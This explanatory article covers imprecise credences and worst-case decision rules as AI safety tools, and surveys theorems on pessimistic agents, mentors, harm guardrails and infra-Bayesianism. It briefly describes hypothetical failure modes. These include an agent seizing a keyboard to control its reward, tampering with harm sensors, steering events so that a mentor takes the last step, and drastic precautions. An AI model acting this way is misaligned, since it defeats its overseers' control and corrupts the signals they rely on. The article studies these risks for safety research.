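# Ambiguity aversion and imprecise credences as safety properties for AI agents

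## Acting on a range of probabilities instead of one

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones, other things equal. An agent has imprecise credences when it holds a range of probabilities for an event because its evidence does not justify a single number. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have studied both ideas for decades, mostly with human decision-makers in mind. Some AI safety researchers propose building one or both into AI agents, hoping that an agent that allows for its own ignorance will take fewer risks with things people cannot get back. Critics expect such an agent to be useless, easy to manipulate, or dangerous in a new way.

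Ambiguity aversion and imprecise credences both amend Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent must assign a single probability, called a precise credence, to everything it is unsure of, even when it has no good grounds for a particular number. It calculates each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

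Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find the extra digits silly, which Clifton takes as a sign that they already accept some imprecision. One reader replied that 0.5 is just as exact, and that the long decimal sounds odd only because it suggests an estimate that new evidence would hardly move. That seems a fair reply to the rain example, but the coin example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) is harder to answer. One coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has seen the other tossed. A precise agent will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 in both cases. It can still register a difference, since one more toss would shift its credence about the untested coin much further, but this does not affect which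 coin it would rather bet on today.

### Credal sets

The alternative is to describe the agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called its credal set. The set is like a committee whose members each assign a precise probability to every event but can disagree with each other. For the well-tested coin, the members agree, or nearly agree, that the probability of heads is 0.5. For the untested coin, the committee may include a member for every probability of heads from 0 to 1.

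An option then has one expected value for each distribution in the credal set C. If E_p(f) is the expected value of option f under distribution p, the lower expectation of f is the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in C, and the upper expectation is the maximum. When C has only one member, the two are equal and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends imprecise credences, in which the agent suspends judgment about which of two outcomes is likelier. The agent's range of probabilities is not a margin of error around a number it would reach if it thought for longer. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of the range are themselves somewhat arbitrary, and argues only that a range is less arbitrary than a single probability.

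### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and a ticket on a colour pays $90 if that colour comes up, so each ball of that colour adds one dollar to the ticket's expected value. Let k be the number of black balls, from 0 to 60, and suppose the agent values every dollar equally.

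| Ticket pays on | Expected value with k black balls | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $k | $0 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | $(90 − k) | $30 | $90 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and many of them also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Each choice looks sensible, but no single probability distribution can justify both. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

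Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people who choose this way do so deliberately and consistently, even though they violate Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a rival explanation, that people offered a bet by a stranger suspect someone has rigged the odds. It also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its reputation suggests. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, adds that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two, which suggests that ambiguity aversion is not a universal human trait. This dispute matters less for designing an artificial agent than for psychology, because a designer can choose the agent's decision rule, but the designer still has to know the rule's other consequences.

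### Three rules for one urn

The simplest rule is maxmin, under which the agent picks the option with the highest lower expectation. This is what "worst-case reasoning" means here. Red has a lower expectation of $30 and black has one of $0, so the agent picks red. In the second pair, "black or yellow" has a lower expectation of $60 and the other option has one of $30, so the agent picks "black or yellow". These are the same choices Ellsberg's subjects made.

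Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy a certain list of conditions if and only if the agent acts as though it were maximizing the lowest expected value over some set of distributions. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as that the agent can rank any two options and that its rankings never form a cycle. The two distinctive ones are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence means that if the agent prefers f to g, it still does after both are mixed with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion means that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it never ranks a mixture of them below either one.

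In the urn example, an agent might prefer a random mixture of two bets to either bet alone. A ticket on black and a ticket on yellow each have a lower expectation of $0. Tossing a fair coin and taking black on heads and yellow on tails hedges against the agent's ignorance of the urn, because the expected value is then k/2 + (60 − k)/2, which is $30 whatever k is.

Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, is a much weaker rule. An option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. The expected value of the red ticket minus that of the black ticket is 30 − k dollars, which ranges from +$30 to −$30. Neither ticket is better under every distribution, so the agent may take either. If $25 in cash is also on offer, taking it is impermissible because the red ticket is worth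 $30 under every distribution.

Being permitted to take either ticket differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would choose red if someone added a dollar to it. Under maximality, the agent may still take either, because red plus a dollar is worth $31 and black could be worth up to $60. The bonus must exceed $30 to rule out black. DiGiovanni treats this insensitivity to small improvements as a practical hallmark of imprecise credences.

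The status quo rule uses the same unanimous comparisons and adds a default. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options and adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to what it already has. An agent with a red or black ticket will not swap it for the other color. An agent with cash will buy a red ticket at any price under $30, but it will not buy a black ticket at any positive price, because there may be no black balls. If it already has a black ticket, it will not sell it for less than $60.

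Hill describes maxmin and the unanimity comparisons behind maximality as giving up different parts of Bayesian theory, so the rules differ in more than how cautious they are. A maxmin agent can always rank its options but violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. In the urn example, yellow pays the same for both tickets in each pair, and the two pairs differ only in what yellow pays. An agent that relies on unanimity respects the principle but leaves some pairs of options unranked.

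*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules using a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Among six options, one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and another pays 2.35 either way. The maxmin agent takes the sure 2.35, because the expected value of the 3-or-2 bet could be as low as 2.28. Maximality permits four of the six options, including the sure payment. The example shows that maxmin can choose an option for its acceptable worst case even though no probability in the range makes it the best of the six. Whether that is a flaw or an advantage depends on what the agent is for. Troffaes also notes that better evidence narrows the credal set and so shortens the list of options that maximality permits, whereas the maxmin rule usually gives a single answer even in complete ignorance.

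### Two things it is easy to confuse with this

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread-out outcomes when the probabilities are known. A risk-averse agent might take a sure $29 over the red ticket, which pays $30 on average, because each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before. Risk aversion cannot explain a preference for red over black. Both tickets pay either $90 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer, however risk-averse, prefers the ticket with the better chance of winning. The maxmin agent above was not risk-averse, since it valued every dollar equally. A designer can therefore give an agent either trait without the other, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

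Many people's first reaction to a credal set is to put probabilities on its members, which makes the agent a precise Bayesian again. If the agent treats all 61 possible numbers of black balls as equally likely, the average number is 30, the probability of black is one third, and the black ticket is worth $30, the same as red. Other weights can give a different probability of black, but always a single one, and, as Hill explains, an agent that simply maximizes expected value with it cannot show Ellsberg's pattern.

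Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a way round this in 2005. An agent could keep a distribution over distributions but average with a penalty for spread. Suppose it takes the square root of the ticket's expected value for each of the 61 compositions, averages the roots, and squares the result. Red is still worth $30, but black is worth a little over $26. This agent is averse to ambiguity even though it has no credal set. Imprecise credences can also occur without ambiguity aversion, as in an agent that follows maximality, which has a credal set but is always permitted to take the black ticket.

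### How large a set?

In the urn example, the credal set seems to follow from the description. In other cases somebody has to choose it, and a great deal depends on the choice. Hill discusses a common complaint against the maxmin rule. If the set contains every conceivable composition of an unknown urn, a maxmin agent prefers a ticket on an urn with one black ball in a hundred to a ticket on the unknown urn. In Ellsberg's case it would turn down the black ticket in favor of one worth 90 cents, which looks too cautious.

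The usual answer is that the agent need not consider every conceivable composition. If it considers only those with 20 to 40 black balls, the black ticket is worth at least $20. It still prefers red, but it no longer prefers the ticket worth 90 cents. However, Hill points out that of two maxmin agents with the same values, the one with the larger credal set is more averse to uncertainty, so an observer cannot tell whether a small set reflects better information or a greater tolerance for uncertainty. Adjusting an AI agent's set therefore changes its beliefs and its tolerance for uncertainty together. Hill prefers a family of nested sets, with larger sets used for higher-stakes decisions. That would at least limit the heavy caution to cases where a mistake would be serious.

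A credal set can also be too large for the agent to learn from evidence. The usual update rule updates each member separately. Suppose each member is certain of one particular composition, and the agent watches a thousand draws, with replacement, that include both black and yellow balls. The evidence eliminates only the members that made it impossible, the ones with no black balls or no yellow ones. The others remain as certain as before, so the black ticket is still worth anything from $1 to $59. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this problem belief inertia. The repairs it lists include leaving out the most extreme distributions from the start and discarding those that gave the evidence a very low probability. Either repair lets the agent learn, but requires another choice about which possibilities to exclude.

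### What the safety proposal claims

The case for building such agents is best taken as several claims, because they rest on different features and could fail separately.

One claim is that an agent acting on a range of probabilities avoids untried actions that could be catastrophic. Suppose a familiar procedure is worth 10 under every distribution in the set, while an untried one is worth 50 under most of them and −1,000 under one. A precise agent tries the new procedure if it gives the disaster a probability below about 4%. A maxmin agent stays with the familiar procedure however many distributions favour the new one. This protection depends on the maxmin rule, because an agent with the same credal set that follows maximality may choose either procedure. Under the status quo rule, the agent keeps to the familiar procedure only if it is already using it. None of the rules helps if the set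 omits the disastrous possibility, as may happen when the agent's hypotheses are all false.

A separate claim is that the agent resists arguments from tiny probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks for 5 units of value now and promises a trillion in return. An agent that gives the promise a precise credence of one in a billion computes an expected return of 1,000 and accepts. If its credal set runs from zero to one in a billion, the lower expectation of accepting is −5, and a maxmin agent refuses. The set has to reach zero, or very near it, because otherwise a larger promise would persuade the agent. If the stranger threatens a loss instead, the worst case is at the top of the range, so the maxmin agent gives the threat the full probability of one in a billion.

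The proposal's supporters also expect the agent to defer to people when it is unsure. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a robot can act at once, hand the decision to a human, or do nothing. The robot does not know what the human wants and has to learn it from the human's stated preferences. They prove that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the human is rational only within limits, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants, and even then this is not guaranteed. The model does not have to be a credal set, since an ordinary probability distribution over the human's wishes also represents uncertainty. In their argument, the incomplete preferences are the human's.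 A person forced to choose between two options that they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and the robot will then mistake indecision for irrationality.

None of the three decision rules produces deference on its own. The agent also needs the option of asking and a reason to take it. Under maxmin, the reason is that asking a trustworthy adviser improves the worst case. Maximality often permits several options, and DiGiovanni argues that an agent can then choose among them on grounds other than total expected value. A standing instruction to ask first could be one such ground, but someone would have to give the agent that instruction.

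### What critics fear

The oldest worry is paralysis. If no option beats the others under every distribution, an agent that acts only when all the distributions agree has no basis for choosing, and under the status quo rule it stays where it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, defenders reply that imprecise credences are meant to represent options that really are incomparable. That is a good reply about belief, but it is less help to someone who has to deploy the agent. DiGiovanni accepts that when beliefs are very imprecise, maximality permits a very wide variety of actions, so an agent that avoids paralysis may still act more or less arbitrarily.

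Critics also expect an agent with imprecise credences to be exploitable. The philosopher Adam Elga showed that such an agent may reject two bets offered one after the other, even though accepting both guarantees a gain. And if other people know that the agent avoids unknown odds, they can steer it away from an option by making the odds seem unclear, without making the option any worse.

The worry most specific to worst-case reasoning is that it will lead an agent to take drastic precautions. The example of the two procedures assumed that the familiar course was safe. Suppose instead that leaving things alone is worth 50 under most distributions and −1,000 under one, while some extreme intervention is worth −200 under all of them. The maxmin agent intervenes, by the same reasoning that made it look prudent in the earlier example.

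The remaining drawback is wasted value. In the urn example, a maxmin agent takes the red ticket even if all 60 other balls are black, and in that case it gives up only $30 of expected value. With a new drug or a better way of running a power grid, the same habit could waste far more, and nobody would see the loss because the agent never tries the option it turned down.

The evidence on these claims and fears includes theorems, thought experiments and game-theoretic models. Theorems about ideal agents hold for every agent that meets their premises, but they do not show whether anyone can build such an agent. A thought experiment works out what a decision rule implies in a particular case. One terrible result refutes the claim that the rule is always safe, but it does not establish how often such cases arise. Game-theoretic models add other parties who know how the agent chooses, and show when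 those parties would gain from exploiting it, given the payoffs the modeller assumed.

The remaining evidence comes from real systems. A credal set is much harder to obtain from a neural network than to write down for an urn, so some experiments test whether a network's measured uncertainty rises where the network is wrong. Other researchers offer language models choices between known and unknown odds and record which they pick. These choices are the most direct evidence about systems people already use, but they are easy to over-interpret. A model that picks the known odds may have learned a decision rule, or it may be reproducing discussions of Ellsberg's experiment from its training data.

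## Theorems on a worst-case agent that can ask a mentor

The maxmin rule guards only against disasters that the credal set contains, so any guarantee about a worst-case agent depends on how the agent gets its set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes building the set from the agent's Bayesian beliefs. The agent is a reinforcement learner, which acts step by step to collect as much reward as it can. At any step it can hand the decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, even one that its designers could not have described to it.

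### How the agent decides

The agent begins with a countable collection of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the agent's latest action. Each model ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), the weights add up to 1, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule after every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy under a model is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

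At each step the agent ranks the models by current weight and adds them to a set, highest weight first, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. This set is the agent's credal set, and the agent chooses its policy by applying the maxmin rule to it. The agent uses the weights only to select the set, so it does not become an ordinary Bayesian.

Suppose four models have weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A routine policy is worth 0.5 under all four, and a new policy is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the others. With β = 0.95, the top set contains three models, so the new policy's worst case is 0.1 and the agent keeps the routine policy. With β = 0.85, the set contains only the first two, so the new policy's worst case is 0.9 and the agent switches to it.

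Without a mentor, a very pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new, and so would seldom learn whether its caution was justified. The agent keeps a second set of beliefs, about what policy the mentor follows, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their current weights, and calculates the policy's value in that world-model. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. In the example with β = 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If the drawn policy's value is 0.8 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

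The agent asks the mentor because its estimate of how well the mentor would do, which is drawn without pessimism, is higher than its worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Two of the results concern performance. With probability 1, as time goes to infinity, the value of the agent's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. Roughly, as long as the mentor seems able to do noticeably better, the agent keeps asking occasionally and sees what the mentor's choices lead to. The models in the top set come to predict the results of such choices correctly, and the mentor's apparent advantage disappears.

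Neither result gives a specific time. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody can bound the agent's total losses in fully general environments, because some contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

The safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let μ be the true world-model and let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action, within the computing limits that define the agent's class of models. Then with probability at least

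1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never brings about E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor took the action that first caused it. The constant c_E is positive and depends on E. The agent needs no definition of E and no warning that E is bad.

The proof uses a world-model μ_E that matches the true model μ exactly until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the two make identical predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights from its prior value, c_E.

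If μ_E is in the top set, any policy that causes E now has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible value. The agent therefore does not cause E, because it prefers any policy whose worst case is positive and asks the mentor if there is none.

The proof must still show that μ_E stays in the top set. The models outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so any model with a weight above 1 − β must be in it. The weight of μ_E is c_E times the weight of the truth, which can fall if the data happen to be misleading. The chance that the truth's weight ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter explain this bound by comparing the reciprocal of the truth's weight to a share price that does not rise on average. If the price had more than a 1/c chance of ever multiplying by c, a trader could expect a profit from buying the share and selling it when that happened.

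### The price in caution

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.5 and c_E is 2^−20, roughly one in a million. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, the designer has to allow for the truth's weight falling to a hundredth of its prior, which is 0.005. The weight of μ_E may then be as low as 0.005 × 2^−20, or about 5 × 10^−9, and 1 − β must be no larger than that. Any hypothesis more probable than about one in 200 million can then block a plan.

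These inputs are generous. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, c_E = 2^−20 means that E can be specified in 20 bits, fewer than a three-letter word takes in ordinary computer text. An event that took 100 bits would require 1 − β to be about 4 × 10^−33. A prior weight of 0.5 for a complete and correct model of the world is also far more than any broad prior would give. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising this weight by letting the mentor act for a long time first, then using the resulting beliefs as the new prior. That would eliminate many false models, but not those that differ from the truth only about things the mentor never does.

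The proof does not depend on E being bad. With β set as above, the same argument covers all recognizable events whose constant is at least 2^−20 simultaneously, because each case rests on the same fact about the truth's weight. The agent will therefore avoid simple unprecedented successes as reliably as simple unprecedented disasters, until the mentor has produced them.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (2020) writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is almost certainly less likely to do better than a human. Cohen does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to justify confidence in its safety. Setting β is also difficult in practice. The designer need not define the catastrophe but has to guess how small c_E might be, which depends on how long a definition of the catastrophe would be.

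A much smaller β might still prevent some of the worst behaviour. Cohen's post imagines an agent in Oxford with two hypotheses about its reward: it tracks either how satisfied the operators are or which keys someone presses on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian that gave the keyboard hypothesis enough weight would seize the keyboard if it could. A pessimist with both hypotheses in its top set would give the seizure a low value, because it is worth little if the first hypothesis is true. This might not require an extreme β, because the set only has to contain one sensible hypothesis that already has substantial weight. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim that it settles the matter.

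### Testing the assumptions

The true world-model has to be in the agent's class, because both μ_E and the limit on bad luck are defined in terms of it. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption easier to accept by allowing very large classes, up to all probabilistic models that a computer could in principle approximate. For the safety theorem, they use every model that runs within chosen limits on time and memory, so the true model has to run within those limits too.

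However, a large class makes the computation infeasible, because the agent has to weigh every model in it and plan through every possible future. The authors describe an algorithm that approximates the policy, but Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable". One idea in the post is to replace the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations and in which the agent's plan turns out badly. No theorem covers this substitute.

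The safety result depends on rewards having a lower bound. The model μ_E can rule out a plan because no model can predict a reward below zero. If rewards had no lower bound, another model in the set might predict something worse for every alternative to E, and the agent could then choose to cause E. The theorem on performance also requires the agent's actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise the agent might keep asking the mentor forever, which would be inefficient but would not affect the safety result.

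The mentor must be safe, since the theorem exempts whatever the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan, which is a weaker demand than having to recognize one, as a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in must do.

The agent may not behave like its mentor, even if the mentor is harmless, as an example in the paper shows. The mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1, whatever the value of β. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% certain that they do not. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would reach that conclusion only with some small probability.

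This is good for reward, because the agent has learned to beat its mentor. But the observer becoming 99% certain is itself an unprecedented event, and a program can easily check for it. An agent pessimistic enough for the safety theorem to cover it will probably not make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. The event is still certain to happen, so the mentor must usually make that final choice, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close. The theorem therefore constrains who takes the last step towards E, but the agent can still make that step likely.

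Cohen's post partly answers this by treating "taking an action that will probably lead to E" as another event that the theorem can cover. But predicting an action's long-run effects may take far more computation than recognizing E when it occurs, so this second event may exceed the computing limits on which the theorem depends.

### Naming the harm

Many of the drawbacks of Cohen and Hutter's theorem come from leaving the catastrophe undefined. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that harm is a yes-or-no variable and that every hypothesis assigns it a probability. It also confines worst-case reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's proposed action if harm is too likely. The agent itself can choose its actions by any method.

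The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps. If the true theory is among them, this estimate cannot be lower than the true probability of harm, whereas an average could be. The guardrail must therefore exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one. It ranks theories by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every step, and the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

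The proof uses the same limit on bad luck as Cohen and Hutter's. With a prior weight of 0.5 for the truth and a failure chance of 1%, α has to be below 0.005, whereas 1 − β had to be about five billionths. The two differ by exactly the factor of 2^20. Cohen and Hutter's set has to be large enough to include μ_E, while the guardrail's has to include only the truth, because the truth already predicts the harm. But the guardrail requires someone to supply data that carry information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

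They also prove a simpler result for data that consist of independent samples from a fixed source. After enough samples, the guardrail can use a single theory, the one with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of samples needed. The authors also call the assumption about the data unrealistic, because an agent that acts on the world changes its own data.

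A toy experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much the guarantee restricts the agent. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and an explosion occurs if any reward exceeds a threshold. The agent's prior is uniform, so the true string starts with a weight of 1/1024, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, which produced few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates. The game is hard by design, since harm consists of getting too much reward, but the results suggest that the agent may be able to do very little at the settings where the guarantee applies.

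As long as the sensors work, records of harm fit a theory about harm itself and a theory about what the sensors record as harm equally well. If an agent ever tampered with the sensors, the data would favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the committee until that happens. If the theory about harm itself counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

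*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the programme with Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own. A trained predictor approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Caution now comes from setting that threshold conservatively rather than from taking the highest estimate in a set.

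Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose deployment would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even with the guardrail in place. This probability is at most C_bad × R_shell. If randomly initialized predictors are sorted into bands by how well they fit the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

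Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because sustaining a harmful plan past the guardrail would take many coordinated errors. They expect the factor to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but the strength of the theorem depends on the two numbers. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor can pass as safe and still contribute to harm if the evidence doesn't indicate a hazard.

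### Asking for help without a prior

Both the pessimistic agent and the guardrails rely on Bayesian updating, which is usually intractable in complex environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian updating. In its model, the agent faces a sequence of situations, and its payoff in each is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that situation. The product of these payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do in the current situation.

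The first theorem shows that unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. One such problem divides a line into many short sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky action. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but the number of steps grows faster than the number of sections, and the risks accumulate.

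The positive theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The other, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, the agent can follow a standard learning algorithm and ask for help whenever the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action the algorithm proposes. As the number of steps grows, the rate of asking falls to zero, and so does the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's. This is a much stronger result than a fall in the average extra risk.

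An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the method to environments where the agent also collects reward and its actions can have permanent effects. The paper proves that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while, as before, the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero.

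This improves on Cohen and Hutter's performance result, which says that the pessimistic agent ends up doing as well as the mentor would from the agent's current position. An agent that had already ruined its prospects would meet that standard, since the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

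The drawback is that the agent may have to ask many questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a bound of about 32,000 questions when n = 1, 530,000 when n = 10 and 930,000 when n = 100. The paper suggests that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably. The agent also has to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the paper acknowledges is a major open problem.

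| Result | Main assumptions | Role of the mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | Truth in the class, bounded rewards, unlimited computation | Always available and never causes the catastrophe | The agent is probably never the first to cause a given event |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Truth in the class, every theory predicts harm | None | The highest plausible estimate is probably never below the true risk |
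| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Dangerous predictors are rare and training does not favour them | None | Training rarely produces a predictor that is dangerous by the posterior's estimate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Learnable mentor policy, local generalization, perfect detection of unfamiliar situations | Always available and almost always safe | Total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero |
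| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | As in 2024, with the state of the environment fully visible | Always available and sets the standard | Average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor goes to zero |

Plaut and colleagues' agents ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, without using a credal set or calculating a worst case. This is enough for the guarantee as long as similar situations call for similar actions, so maxmin isn't necessary for building an agent that defers to people. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, maxmin adds protection when no notion of similarity is available, but that protection depends on the truth having a positive prior weight. The 2024 guardrail also depends on this. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent samples, the weight moves to whichever theories come closest to predicting those data. Such theories may fit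 every past observation well and still be wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

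## Theorems for agents whose models are all wrong

The safety theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues assume that the agent's set of models includes the true model of the world. This is almost certainly false for an agent acting in the real world. When every model in the set is wrong, the agent is misspecified, and a Bayesian agent with precise credences can then become steadily more confident without becoming more accurate.

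### How evidence produces false confidence

Suppose an agent runs a plant with a pressure gauge and a bypass valve. The gauge actually reads high 60% of the time, and opening the valve would wreck the plant. The agent has two models, both false, which it initially considers equally likely. In the first, the gauge reads high 70% of the time and opening the valve is harmless. In the second, the gauge reads high 30% of the time and opening the valve would wreck the plant.

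Each high reading multiplies the odds on the first model by 7/3, and each low reading divides them by 7/3. After 100 readings, 60 of them high, the odds are (7/3)^20, or about 23 million to one. If opening the valve gains 1 when harmless and loses 1,000 otherwise, the agent opens it. The agent has never seen any evidence about the valve, and trusts the first model about it only because that model is closer to the truth about the gauge. More readings would make the agent even more confident.

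In other cases the agent's beliefs never settle. Suppose the agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and that the tosses are independent, and it starts by treating every bias as equally likely. But the tosses come in runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. When a run ends, about two thirds of all the tosses so far match it, so the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not appear at all in the next run. After a million tosses the agent is sure of the probability of heads to within about a tenth of a percentage point, yet its estimate keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

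A designer cannot solve this problem by adding the true model to the agent's list. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it, so a family of models that included an exact description would be intractably large. The problem is worse when the environment contains other learners. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if both players learn well, at least one of them may face an opponent it had ruled out.

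### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose models are all wrong, and presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. One of their examples is the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0, which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all environments with that property. The agent chooses its policy by applying the maxmin rule to this set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the policy's lower expectation.

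In the plant, one such hypothesis is that the gauge reads high between 50% and 70% of the time and that the valve may or may not be harmless. This hypothesis is true, although both precise models were false. An agent that held this hypothesis would leave the valve shut.

At least one of the agent's hypotheses still has to be true, but a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. However, a vaguer hypothesis also guarantees less. "Anything may happen" is certainly true but guarantees nothing. It is unclear whether any description of the real world is both vague enough to be true and detailed enough to be useful. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 introduction by Brittany Gelb, includes an encouraging result that an agent can group the states of a complicated process, treat what happens within each group as ambiguous, and still get a performance guarantee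 for the full process.

The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. In a classical mixture, it gives each hypothesis a weight and takes the weighted average of the lower expectations. In a Knightian mixture, it pools the sets without weights and takes the worst case over the pool. Suppose an action is worth 10 under hypothesis A and anything from −30 to 20 under hypothesis B. A classical mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives it a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, while a Knightian mixture gives it −30. If every set has a single member and all the mixing is classical, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

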